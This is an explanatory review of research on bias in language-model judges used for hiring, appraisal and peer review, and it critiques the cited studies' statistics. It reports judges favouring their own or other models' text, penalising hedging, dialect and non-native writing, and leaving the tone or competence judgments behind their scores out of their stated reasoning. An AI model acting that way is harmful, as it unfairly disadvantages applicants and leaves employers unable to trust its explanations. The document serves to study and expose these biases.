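The instruction removed 62% of the gap for LLaMA 3.3 70B, but only 26% for GPT-4o and 17% for DeepSeek-V3. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose their own summaries about 80% of the time. The press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business states that the two remedies reduced the bias by more than half, but the instruction did so for only one of the three models.

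Xu and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the instruction partly disrupts self-recognition. But the instruction mentions AI and humans in general, not the judge's own text. It may also have made the judge penalize anything that sounded like AI, which would lower the measured bias by adding an opposite one. Researchers could test this by giving the judge pairs in which the AI-written summary is clearly better. If the instruction made the judge choose the human-written summary instead, it would be overcorrecting.

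### Voting with two tiny models

Voting seems to work better, removing 60% to 71% of the gap, though two voters who ignored the text would have removed half of it.

Suppose GPT-4o chooses its own summary 91% of the time and each of the other two voters tosses a coin. Both coins favour GPT-4o's summary a quarter of the time, and it wins whatever GPT-4o thinks. The coins disagree half the time, and then GPT-4o decides. In the remaining quarter, both coins favour the human summary and outvote GPT-4o:

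```
GPT-4o's summary wins:  0.25 + 0.50 × 0.91 = 0.705
human summary wins:     0.25 + 0.50 × 0.09 = 0.295
remaining gap:          0.705 − 0.295 = 0.41
```

The gap falls from 82 points to 41. Any starting gap would halve, because the large model decides only half of the pairs and coin flips decide the rest, giving each source an equal chance.

The apparent fairness of LLaMA 3.2 1B, the smallest model, could be a sign that it can't tell summaries apart. When Xu and colleagues had it judge its own summaries against human ones, their regression could hardly predict its choices. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (perfect prediction), the regression scored 0.005 for this model, 0.06 for LLaMA 3.2 3B and 0.92 for GPT-4o. This evidence is indirect, because in the vote the small models judged the larger models' summaries.

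The small models reduced the gap by more than half, which is more than independent coin tosses would have done. They could have done this without good judgement. If the two small voters have no preference for either source, they can outvote the large model only on pairs where they agree, so the share of the gap that the vote removes equals the share of pairs on which they agree. To match the results, they would have to agree on 60% to 71% of pairs.

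A shared position bias could produce that much agreement. If each small model picked whichever summary came first 75% of the time, regardless of content, they would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. The order was random, so their votes would favor AI-written and human summaries equally. The panel would then look much fairer than GPT-4o alone, even though two of its three members were choosing mostly by position.

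Noise also weakens good decisions. If a judge picks the better of two candidates 90% of the time, adding two coin tosses to the vote reduces that to 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 70%. Xu and colleagues report how much voting reduced the bias, but not how often the panel still chose the better candidate. An employer who wants to use such a panel should first test it on pairs with a known difference in qualifications, like those Castleman and colleagues built. If accuracy falls along with the bias, the employer would do better to score the facts in each résumé and leave out the summary.

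## Applicants who use different AI tools

If every applicant uses AI, a judge's preference for AI-written text no longer gives some of them an advantage, but their choice of tool still might. Xu and colleagues compared only a few models' summaries with each other. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with cover letters by eleven models. The judges tended to favor the same models' letters and gave the lowest scores to letters from small models that run on a laptop. The differences shrank when the judge could also read the CV, but they could still keep a strong applicant off a shortlist.

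### Eleven writers and nine judges

Pagan and colleagues used real CVs and ten real job advertisements, for posts from primary school teacher to chief financial officer. For each job, they used a measure of textual similarity to choose 25 CVs that fitted the advertisement well and 25 that fitted it moderately. They left out very poor matches because early tests had shown that these were too easy for the judges to reject.

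Eleven models then wrote a letter for every candidate. Nine, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, ran on a company's servers. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on an applicant's own computer. The prompt set a length of 350 to 400 words, instructed the model to leave out anything it was unsure of, and required every letter to end with the name "Alexis".

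The nine hosted models also served as judges. They scored one application at a time from 1 to 10, and saw either the CV alone, the letter alone or both. Each judge repeated each score four times:

```
CV alone:         500 candidates × 9 judges × 4 runs =  18,000
letter alone:   5,500 letters    × 9 judges × 4 runs = 198,000
CV and letter:  5,500 letters    × 9 judges × 4 runs = 198,000
total:                                                 414,000
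```

All eleven letters for a candidate were based on the same CV, so if a judge consistently scored one model's letters higher, the reason had to be in the letters.

### The preference gap

Pagan and colleagues call their main measure the relative preference gap. For one judge and one writer, it is the average over all 500 candidates of:

```
judge's score with this writer's letter
− judge's average score with all eleven letters for the same candidate
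```

If a candidate's eleven letters average 5.0 and the one by Gemini 3.5 Flash gets 5.4, that candidate contributes 0.4 to the gap for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

When the judges saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average gap, at 0.45 points, followed by GPT-4o-mini at 0.44. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, at −0.53. The judges largely agreed on this ranking. The correlation between two judges' rankings of the same candidate's eleven letters averaged 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

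Once the CV was visible, the largest average gap fell from 0.45 to 0.12, and the correlation between judges' rankings fell to 0.27. GPT-5-mini rose from −0.12 to 0.12 and tied for first place, while GPT-4o-mini dropped to −0.05. An applicant who chose a tool because its letters scored well without the CV could therefore have chosen badly for an employer who also reads CVs.

Another way to compare the writers is to count how often one model's letter outscores another's for the same candidate, with ties counting as half a win. The table gives both measures for five of the writers. The win rates leave out judges that were assessing their own letters.

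| Writer | Average gap, letter alone | Win rate, CV and letter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.45 | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.12 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.19 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (local) | −0.26 | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (local) | −0.53 | 36% |

The two local models came last with or without the CV. Pagan and colleagues see this as a disadvantage for applicants who can't pay for AI. But the local models were also very small, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of running locally. Applicants without a subscription can also use the free versions of commercial chatbots, so fewer people may depend on a local model than Pagan and colleagues assume.

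No recruiters scored the letters. Recruiters might also have preferred the letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, in which case part of the gap would reflect real differences in the quality of the writing.

### Shared taste and self-preference

With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored applications with its own letters 0.22 points above its average. The figure was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini and 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference.

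These figures also reflect any quality that other judges saw in the letters. The average gaps of the three favoured writers were 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12, so most of the other judges must have liked their letters too. Subtracting the other eight judges' average leaves a self-preference of about 0.13 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.08 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other judges therefore shared nearly all of Gemini 3.5 Flash's apparent preference for its own letters.

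Self-preference may be stronger in some newer models. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had models from three companies write 90 essays, academic texts and reports, and then score the writing from 0 to 10. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's general quality, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own model family 0.34 points higher and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's 0.55 higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's 0.28 lower. The judges saw only the prose, so the findings are most relevant to cover letters judged alone, and also seeing a CV might shrink the effect.

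Wording seems to matter for self-preference. Chae and colleagues removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 items from a fixed list of 200 story elements. The models then judged the selections. Each model's choices followed recognisable patterns, but the judges showed no overall self-preference after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge.

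### When the judge sees a label

The judges in the cover-letter experiment didn't know which tool had written each letter, and telling them might have changed the scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), three models each wrote one blog post on each of ten subjects, then judged all 30 posts with no labels, true labels or false ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose its own post as the best of three 47% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels and 18% when its posts were labelled "Gemini".

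Labelling a post "Claude" tended to help it and labelling it "Gemini" tended to harm it, regardless of its actual source. Labels changed the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of qualities such as coherence by at most 12 points out of 100. With only ten subjects, the exact figures are uncertain. As with the paired CVs, having to choose a winner probably magnified slight preferences.

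Brand reputation can't be the whole explanation. Chae and colleagues used labels that named no model, only "your own selection" or "another language model", and scores were 0.43 points higher with the first label on a seven-point scale. For research proposals, the own-work label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

Labels still change the scores that newer models give, though the average effect is small. Popov had three of these models score four human-written documents and changed only the file name. Compared with a neutral or human name, a name such as "Document_from_ChatGPT" lowered the score by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

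The effects on some documents were larger than these averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an article about chess 0.77 points higher when the file name credited a rival model than when it credited nobody, but the same change lowered its score for a teaching assignment by 0.11 points. None of these experiments used job applications, but removing file names and other labels before scoring is an easy precaution.

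### Displaced candidates

A gap of a tenth of a point matters only if it changes who gets through. To measure this, Pagan and colleagues first ranked the 50 candidates for a job by the judge's scores for their CVs alone, and treated the top 25 as the strong candidates. They then gave the strong candidates letters written by one model and the others letters written by a second model, and had the judge score the CVs and letters together. The displacement rate is the share of strong candidates who drop out of the top 25.

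Some candidates change places even if everyone uses the same tool, so that rate has to come off:

```
net displacement = rate when the two groups use different writers
                   − rate when both groups use the strong candidates' writer
```

When the same model wrote the letters for both groups, an average of 8.2% of the strong candidates lost their places, or about two of 25. In the worst pairing, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the strong candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the others'. This added a net displacement of 7.3 percentage points, or about 1.8 candidates. Around four strong candidates therefore lost their places, nearly half of them because of the difference in tools.

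Pagan and colleagues describe the 8.2% as scoring noise, but some of it may be legitimate, because a letter can draw attention to something relevant that the judge missed in the CV.

The result also depends on the judge. The 7.3 points are an average over nine judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the worst pairings reached 12.8 points, or 3.2 of 25 candidates.

Most employers would probably see a smaller effect than this. The worst of the 110 pairings assumes that every strong candidate uses the weakest tool and every other candidate uses one of the best. In a real pool, both groups would use a mixture of tools, so fewer strong candidates would lose places, but this wouldn't help the ones who used a weak tool.

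It is also unclear how strong the strong candidates were. The 25 CVs that best fitted each advertisement averaged only 4.2 out of 10 when scored on their own, and the scoring guide reserved 7 and above for strong matches. Nobody in the pool had applied for the job, whereas real applicants mostly choose jobs they think they can do. Recruiters didn't check the ranking either, so a "displaced" candidate is someone the judge had ranked higher before it was given the letters.

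An employer can't simply pick the least biased judge, because which judge that is depends on what it reads. Pagan and colleagues had each judge rank the eleven writers for every candidate, and added up how far each writer's average rank was from the middle. A judge with no preference would score 0, and one that always produced the same order would score 30. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased judge on letters alone, at 11.2, and the least biased with the CV, at 6.3. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 10.7 to 14.9 when the CV was added. Pagan and colleagues want employers to repeat such tests as models change, a form of audit discussed in a later section.

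### What the judges reward

To find out which features affected the judges' scores, Pagan and colleagues measured several features of each letter, including its word count, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement. They measured similarity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature was worth when the judges were given only the letter.

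Scores depended far more on a letter's closeness to the advertisement than on anything else. A letter one standard deviation closer than average scored about 0.83 points higher, while a letter one standard deviation more readable than average scored 0.30 points higher. All nine judges also gave higher scores to longer letters and lower scores to those with many paragraphs.

These preferences fit the ranking of the writers fairly well. GPT-4o-mini's letters were 0.59 standard deviations closer to the advertisement than average, which predicts a bonus of 0.59 × 0.83, or about 0.49 points. The actual gap was 0.44 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the least readable letters. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote the shortest, averaging 288 words, well below the length specified in the prompt, so part of its low ranking may be a penalty for short letters.

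The regression may also explain why GPT-4o-mini lost its lead when the CV was visible. The judges then gave as much weight to closeness to the CV as to closeness to the advertisement. GPT-4o-mini's letters were closer to the advertisement, and GPT-5-mini's were closer to the CV.

GPT-4o-mini's letters tend to stay close to the job advertisement, but of the nine judges, it gave the least credit for that closeness when it was given only the letter. Its letters did well because the other judges gave closeness more credit.

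The regression probably overstates how much wording influenced the judges, because it includes features of the letters but not of the candidates. Stronger candidates' letters tended to be easier to read, and they were closer to the advertisement because they were based on CVs that were closer to it. Some of the 0.83 points may therefore reflect the strength of the candidate rather than the wording of the letter.

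A second analysis deals with this problem. It starts with the job, the judge and the judge's score for the CV alone, then adds either the writer's name or the measured features of the letter. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each version explains.

| What the analysis includes | Letter alone | CV and letter |
|---|---|---|
| Job, judge and CV score | 66.9% | 90.6% |
| The same, plus the writer's name | 69.5% | 91.1% |
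| The same, plus features of the letter | 70.6% | 91.0% |

Pagan and colleagues conclude that the judges can be only slightly influenced by a hidden "writer fingerprint", meaning a trace of the model that the measured features miss. That is plausible, since the features explain about as much of the variation as knowing which model wrote the letter does. But the two could explain different parts of the variation. Adding the writing model to the analysis after the features would show whether it explains anything more. The analysis also pools all nine judges, so it would largely miss a judge that recognised and favoured only its own letters. The evidence that the judges share a taste is therefore stronger than the evidence against a fingerprint.

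When the judges could see the CV, the applicant's choice of AI writing tool explained only about half a percentage point of the variation in scores. Scores differed far more between applicants and between judges than between tools.

### Is matching the advertisement style or merit?

A good cover letter should address the job. If an accountant has used the software named in an advertisement, that experience is relevant to the employer and worth mentioning. When one candidate's letter matches the advertisement more closely than another's, part of the difference may reflect merit.

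That argument doesn't work when two tools write about the same candidate. The qualifications are identical, so a closer match can only come from a shrewder choice of facts or words, or from exaggeration. All eleven models also shifted towards the advertisement's language when the CV was a weaker fit. Pagan and colleagues suggest that the models were compensating for thin material. Seeing the letter instead of the CV also helped weaker candidates more, raising scores by an average of 2.2 points for those with moderately fitting CVs and 1.9 for the others.

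Before AI, employers could also take a well-matched letter as a sign that the applicant had made an effort. Economists call this a costly signal, and it is informative because sending it is more worthwhile for good applicants than for weak ones. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with a price and a brief letter. Their data covered 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs, and they used a language model to grade how well letters fitted the job.

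Before ChatGPT came out, raising that grade by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs that paid $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value letters that fit the job. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-fitting letters, and among those hired, a better fit predicted a completed job with a five-star rating.

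By 2024 the grade no longer predicted a five-star job, and its value to employers had fallen to about $15. Letters from the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9 out of 18 for fit, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. The tool's letters that took longer fitted the job slightly worse.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market with no informative letters. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Good workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers had little besides price to judge them by. The simulation assumes a complete loss of the signal, which the data don't show.

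*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found a milder outcome on the same platform in the five months after it introduced its AI letter tool in April 2023. The correlation between a closely matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' records on the platform, which may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job. But the study found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs.

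Employers on Freelancer.com learned to discount letters that closely matched the advertisement, while the judge models tested in 2026 still gave a close match more weight than anything else. A judge model's scoring doesn't change after disappointing hires unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions. For an employer who uses one, a close match is now poor evidence of effort, and looking for the relevant experience in the CV is safer.

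Applicants may still gain from editing what the tool writes. Most workers on Freelancer.com sent AI-written letters with little or no editing. Cui and colleagues found that when the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, or about two thirds above the usual rate for AI-assisted letters. Editing may not have caused the whole increase, since people probably put more effort into applying for jobs that suit them.

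## Manner of speaking, culture and attitude in interviews and résumés

Applicants can have an AI tool write their cover letters, but in an interview they mostly use their own words. Some hedge every statement, some learned the language as adults, and some speak a dialect. Judge models often score these people lower even when their answers have much the same content as other applicants' answers. Human interviewers do this too, and the models probably learned much of this bias from human writing.

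When a language model assesses what people say, style bias can arise in three ways. The model may score two applicants differently for the same answer because one sounds surer. It may judge a manner of speaking that comes from the speaker's culture or first language, so that any penalty falls on a whole group. Or it may judge an attitude, such as distrust of AI, that has little to do with the job.

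### Confident and hedged answers

Hedging means softening a statement with phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" or "sort of". In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) collected 100 interview questions for software engineers and gave each a confident and a hedged answer that were meant to have the same content. In each simulated interview, a model scored each of ten answers separately, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means the answer meets requirements. The model was then given its own scores and comments and chose whether to advance the candidate, advance with reservations, or reject. Each of seven open-weight models conducted 20 interviews in each style.

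Hedging lowered the average score from 3.28, just above "meets requirements", to 2.61, which is below it. That is a drop of about 20%. The paper's abstract gives 25.6% because it divides the gap by the hedged score. The gap ranged from about 0.4 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models were also less likely to advance hedging candidates without reservations, though the paper shows these decisions only in a chart.

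An employer might reasonably mark a candidate down for hedging in verbal communication, which was one of the ten scoring categories. But hedging also affected how the models judged technical knowledge. In its comments on 11 interviews in each style, Llama 3.3 70B credited seven of the confident candidates with at least a basic understanding, compared with two of the hedging ones.

Some of the gap may be justified, because the paired answers aren't fully equivalent. When asked about balancing several projects, the hedging candidate says "I try to prioritize tasks" and mentions keeping track of deadlines. The confident candidate mentions using task management tools, which the hedging candidate doesn't.

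A hedge can also be informative. An engineer who says a repair will "probably" work, when it might not, is more useful than one who always sounds certain. A good judge should therefore penalize a hedge only when the candidate should have been sure. Researchers could test whether a model does this by pairing a confident wrong answer with a hedged right one, which Kharchenko and colleagues didn't do.

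They chose hedging partly because women hedge more than men, but the difference in interviews is small. The study they cite counted 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men. One of their sample answers has a hedge in 18 words, or about 55 per 1,000, while its confident counterpart has none. If the penalty grows in proportion to the number of hedges, the difference between women and men would cost women only about 0.02 points:

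```
0.67 × (22.1 − 20.3) / 55 ≈ 0.02
```

This rough estimate suggests that the penalty matters much more for individuals who hedge a lot than for women as a group.

Human interviewers have a similar preference. In *Employment Interview Outcomes and Speech Style Effects* (2002), students and professionals who listened to taped interviews rated candidates who spoke in a "powerful" style, which avoids hedges and hesitation, as more competent and employable. But according to *Impression management and interview and job performance ratings*, which pools many earlier studies, self-focused tactics such as talking up one's achievements work better in interviews than in job performance ratings. Interviewers may therefore give too much credit for self-assurance, and a model that imitates them would do the same.

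### Attempts to remove the hedging penalty

Kharchenko and colleagues first told the models not to mark answers down for hedging, which reduced the average gap from 0.67 to 0.60. They then added examples of equivalent answers and asked the models to explain their reasoning before scoring. That brought the average down to 0.52, but the gap grew for two of the seven models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

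Training the models further to give both versions of an answer the same score worked better, reducing the average gap to 0.23. The researchers describe this as a 66% reduction, but they didn't have the computing resources to train the two largest models, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had the widest gap. The five models they did train started with an average gap of 0.55, so the reduction was about 59%. One of those five, OLMoE, hardly improved.

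The paper reports how far the gaps shrank, but not whether the trained models could still tell good answers from bad ones.

### Indian and British interviews

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, used real speech instead of scripted answers. They recorded video interviews with 100 Indian students and 100 people living in the UK or Ireland, all of them looking for work. Each person answered five general questions, such as "Tell me about yourself". Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names of people and places with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 194 usable transcripts from 1 to 5 on each of four traits.

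The Indian transcripts scored lower than the UK ones on everything except self-promotion, where Gemini's scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Depending on the trait, the median score was between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian group and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the UK group.

Rao and colleagues used a regression to test whether language explained the gap. They adjusted for variety of vocabulary, sentence length, ease of reading, hedging, and assertive words. The table shows the UK group's remaining lead after these adjustments, and how much of the variation in scores group membership and the five language measures explained together.

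| Trait | Remaining UK lead, in points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 0.44 | 23% |
| Positive impression | 0.49 | 22% |
| Self-promotion | 0.28 | 17% |
| Storytelling | 0.83 | 29% |

At least 70% of the variation in each trait therefore came from something else, which could include what people said. Longer sentences and simpler language were both associated with lower scores. Hedging made no significant difference, perhaps because real speakers differ less in how much they hedge than the scripted answers did.

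More varied vocabulary was, surprisingly, associated with lower scores for self-promotion and storytelling. The measure of variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and this ratio usually falls as a text gets longer. The models may therefore have given higher scores to people who said more. The regression didn't include answer length, so it can't rule this out.

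Rao and colleagues suspect that the models favour Western ways of speaking. Their data fit that explanation, but the UK group may also have given better answers. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. No recruiters scored the transcripts, so the models' scores can't be compared with human ones.

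In a second test, the researchers put different names into 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest that the speaker was a man or a woman, North or South Indian, and upper or lower caste. Region and caste had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores. Gender had a small effect on the scores for two traits, but it disappeared in follow-up comparisons. All the names were Indian, so we can't tell from this test whether a British name would have raised the scores. The test also doesn't help explain the gap between the two groups, because those transcripts had no names.

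Whether these traits are relevant depends on the job. The prompt described good storytelling as covering the situation, task, action and result. That skill is useful in sales, but for many other jobs it mostly shows that the applicant knows how interviews work. The models also had to rate whether the interviewee "looked competent", although they had only a transcript.

### The same email from a learner and a native speaker

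*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) controls the content much better and also has human ratings. It uses emails by learners of Japanese, such as requests for a recommendation letter, and native speakers' rewrites of them. The researchers asked 1,536 native speakers to read one email each and rate its writer from 1 to 5 on fluency, status (intelligent, competent, educated) and solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate). Six models rated the same emails without information about who had written them.

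People rated the learners 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on status and 0.49 lower on solidarity. All six models also rated the learners lower on all three scales. GPT-5.4's gaps were close to people's on fluency (0.95) and status (0.62), but smaller on solidarity (about 0.2).

The fluency ratings are partly fair, since an employer may need someone who writes clear Japanese. The lower ratings for intelligence are much harder to defend, because the emails had the same content. People have this prejudice too, and the two smallest models showed it least. The prejudice also fits with the harsh grammar marks Llama 3.1 70B gave English learners' essays.

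The models were less inclined than people to see learners as cold or untrustworthy. The models' scores also varied with the learner's first language, while people's scores showed no significant differences by first language. Orita and colleagues suggest that models react to details of the text and people to the writer's status as an outsider. That may be right, but the human ratings were also noisier. Each email had only about four human raters, who often disagreed, so the study could easily have missed a small difference between learners.

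Reading a model's explanations wouldn't reliably reveal the problem. At most 11% of the models' comments mentioned competence, even though the models rated the learners as less competent. *Biases in the Blind Spot* reports a similar pattern for loan applications. Gemma 3 27B approved about four percentage points more applications when the text was formal than when it was casual, but only 2.4% of its reasoning mentioned the tone.

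Missing articles have a less consistent effect. Kharchenko and colleagues removed words such as "the" and "a" from interview answers, which speakers of Korean or Slavic languages often leave out in English. Four of the seven models gave these answers significantly different scores. The paper doesn't report the size of the effect, so it's unclear whether it would matter in a hiring decision.

### Dialect

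In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues showed that models associated African American English with negative traits such as laziness, even when the prompts didn't mention race. They adapted the matched-guise test, in which listeners rate the same message in two dialects. The models' open statements about African Americans were comparatively positive, so asking about race directly would not have revealed the prejudice. Neither larger models nor training on human feedback removed it.

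Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test with 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations into standard American English. Three models rated each tweet for 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. When given one tweet at a time, the models rated the standard versions better, but most of the effects were small or moderate. The effects mostly grew when the models were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half.

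This resembles the result for names on CVs, where a preference for women barely showed when CVs were scored one at a time but was clear when they were compared side by side. An employer can probably reduce dialect bias by having each applicant scored separately, but this won't remove it. Training a model to give both versions the same ratings narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others.

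Tweets are a poor substitute for interviews, because many people who use a dialect with friends switch to standard language with an employer. But the bias extends beyond one dialect. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested African American English and two Nigerian varieties of English and found covert bias in housing judgements.

Training may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. It also cites evidence that reward models, which developers use to train chatbots to give responses people prefer, tend to give lower scores to text in this dialect.

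### Accents in recorded interviews

An accent can be heard only in a recording, and human interviewers react to it. Maindidze, Randall and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews*, pooled studies with thousands of participants and found that interviewers favoured standard accents by 0.46 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average applicant with a non-standard accent would outscore only about a third of those with a standard one.

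The penalty was no larger for jobs that require a lot of speaking, and it didn't depend significantly on how easy the applicant was to understand. Interviewers therefore can't easily justify it by saying that customers and colleagues have to understand a new employee. The penalty was closely related to stereotypes about competence. Experience doesn't seem to reduce the bias. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024) describes a 22-study review that found no evidence that HR professionals were less biased than other people.

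There is less evidence on models that listen to recordings. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) played 12 audio models recordings of 406 people from six first-language groups reading the same English paragraph. In one of five tasks, the model acted as a senior HR manager and assessed the speaker's competence, interaction style, cultural fit and pay. The researchers measured how much the assessments differed between the six groups on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100.

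The average for the HR task was only 2.3, compared with 8 to 12 for tasks such as recommending hobbies or writing a story about the speaker. Four models scored exactly zero, and only DeSTA showed a significant difference. In a second collection, with 24 speakers who each read 400 sentences, seven of the 12 models showed significant differences in the HR task, but the average was still about 2.

These results are less reassuring than they sound, because the test would miss the most likely kind of bias. All the speakers had foreign accents, so a model that marked every foreign accent down by the same amount would score zero for bias. The speakers also read a set text that didn't answer an interview question, and a model could have given everyone the same poor assessment for that reason alone.

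Speech models do react to accents in other situations. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that they gave less helpful answers to users with Eastern European accents. Those answers won 31.6% of comparisons with answers given to users with other accents. The models were equally polite to everyone, so an employer couldn't detect the difference from the models' tone.

Employers can hide a candidate's accent from the model by giving it a transcript, but the transcript still shows dialect and grammar. Transcription software also tends to make more mistakes with non-Western accents. Rao and colleagues checked 30% of their transcripts and found that most of the errors were in names, which they had replaced anyway.

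Employers shouldn't mix recordings and transcripts when people score candidates. Carrier Management (2015) describes an experiment in which people who heard a candidate's pitch rated the candidate as more intelligent than people who read the same words did.

### Applicants who distrust AI

In the experiment on attitudes, Mao and colleagues took 566 real résumés that didn't mention AI and had GPT-4o rewrite each applicant's self-introduction in four ways. One expressed trust in AI, one mentioned using it without taking a position, one was sceptical and stressed human oversight, and one didn't mention AI. Seven models then compared the versions in pairs.

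The table gives wins minus losses against the sceptical version, as a percentage of all pairs. A score of 81 means about 90 wins and 10 losses in 100 pairs if there are no ties. The last column gives the results when the résumés belonged to different applicants in the same occupation.

| Judge | Trusting, same applicant | Neutral, same applicant | No mention of AI, same applicant | Trusting, different applicants |
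|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 46 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 79 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 62 | 54 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 81 | 58 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 16 | 6 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 72 | 62 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 72 | 21 | 4 |

Every model preferred each of the other versions to the sceptical one, but more enthusiasm didn't always help. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral version to the trusting one by 34 points, while GPT-4o preferred the trusting version by 37.

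Mao and colleagues found that the penalty for attitude almost disappeared when they compared different applicants. They compared each pair twice, swapping the applicants' attitudes the second time, and counted the result as a tie if the same person won both times. Attitude therefore rarely outweighed differences in experience and skill, though it could still decide between closely matched applicants.

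It is also hard to change the attitude expressed in a résumé without changing anything else. The instructions for the neutral version described someone who documents assumptions and keeps work traceable, while the instructions for the version without AI emphasised planning, reliability and meeting deadlines. If these qualities appeared in the résumés, a judge could have had good reasons to prefer those résumés.

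GPT-4o showed much the same pattern for chefs and fitness staff as for jobs that involve AI, where an applicant's attitude to AI may matter. Scepticism is an advantage in some jobs, since an employer may well want someone who checks an AI system's work. Mao and colleagues also had GPT-4o play company board members and vote on proposals. Boards instructed to trust AI approved 87% of the flawed proposals, while sceptical boards approved 15%. Both approved nearly all the sound ones. This shows how a model acts out its instructions, not how real managers behave.

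Researchers have studied for decades how human interviewers respond to hedging and accents, but Mao and colleagues didn't show recruiters the résumés they tested, so recruiters may or may not share the models' penalty for sceptics.

### Scoring merit and attitude separately

Mao and colleagues tried to remove the bias by changing the scoring form. The judge had to give separate scores for skills, impact and professionalism, and record the applicant's attitude to AI in another field that didn't count towards the total. They compared this with telling the judge to ignore attitudes unless they showed relevant competence. The table gives GPT-4o's preference for the first version in each pair, and a negative number means it preferred the second.

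| Comparison | Original prompt | Told to ignore attitude | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting or neutral | 37 | −42 | −11 |
| Trusting or no mention | 81 | 4 | 14 |
| Neutral or no mention | 81 | 74 | 50 |
| Trusting or sceptical | 81 | 59 | 54 |
| Neutral or sceptical | 79 | 92 | 78 |
| No mention or sceptical | 13 | 82 | 63 |

Using separate scores greatly reduced the advantage that applicants who trusted AI had over those who didn't mention it. But applicants who were sceptical of AI did much worse than before against those who didn't mention it. Mao and colleagues suggest that the judge counted remarks about human oversight only as attitude, not as possible signs of competence.

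Alternatively, GPT-4o may originally have given credit for any mention of AI, including a sceptical one. That credit would have hidden most of the penalty for scepticism, and removing it would have exposed the penalty. This would also explain why the simple instruction had the same side effect.

The rewrites changed only the self-introduction, so an employer could avoid this bias by leaving that paragraph out, but the judge would also lose any useful information the applicant put there.

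## Peer review, performance appraisal and promotion

Managers and colleagues write much of an employee's promotion file, whereas job applicants usually write their own résumés. A judge model's bias toward certain writing styles could therefore help or harm employees because of wording they didn't choose.

The best evidence on long records comes from peer review, in which researchers assess papers submitted to a conference or journal. Like a promotion file, a paper is long and takes expertise to judge, and careers can depend on the decision. Most of the tests use papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews and rejected papers public.

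### AI-written papers

For the simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025, updated 2026), Li, Gu and colleagues took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had two DeepSeek models write a matching paper for each, using the same keywords. Three models then reviewed all 200 papers and accepted those with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

| Reviewer | Average score, human-written | Average score, AI-written | Accepted, human-written | Accepted, AI-written |
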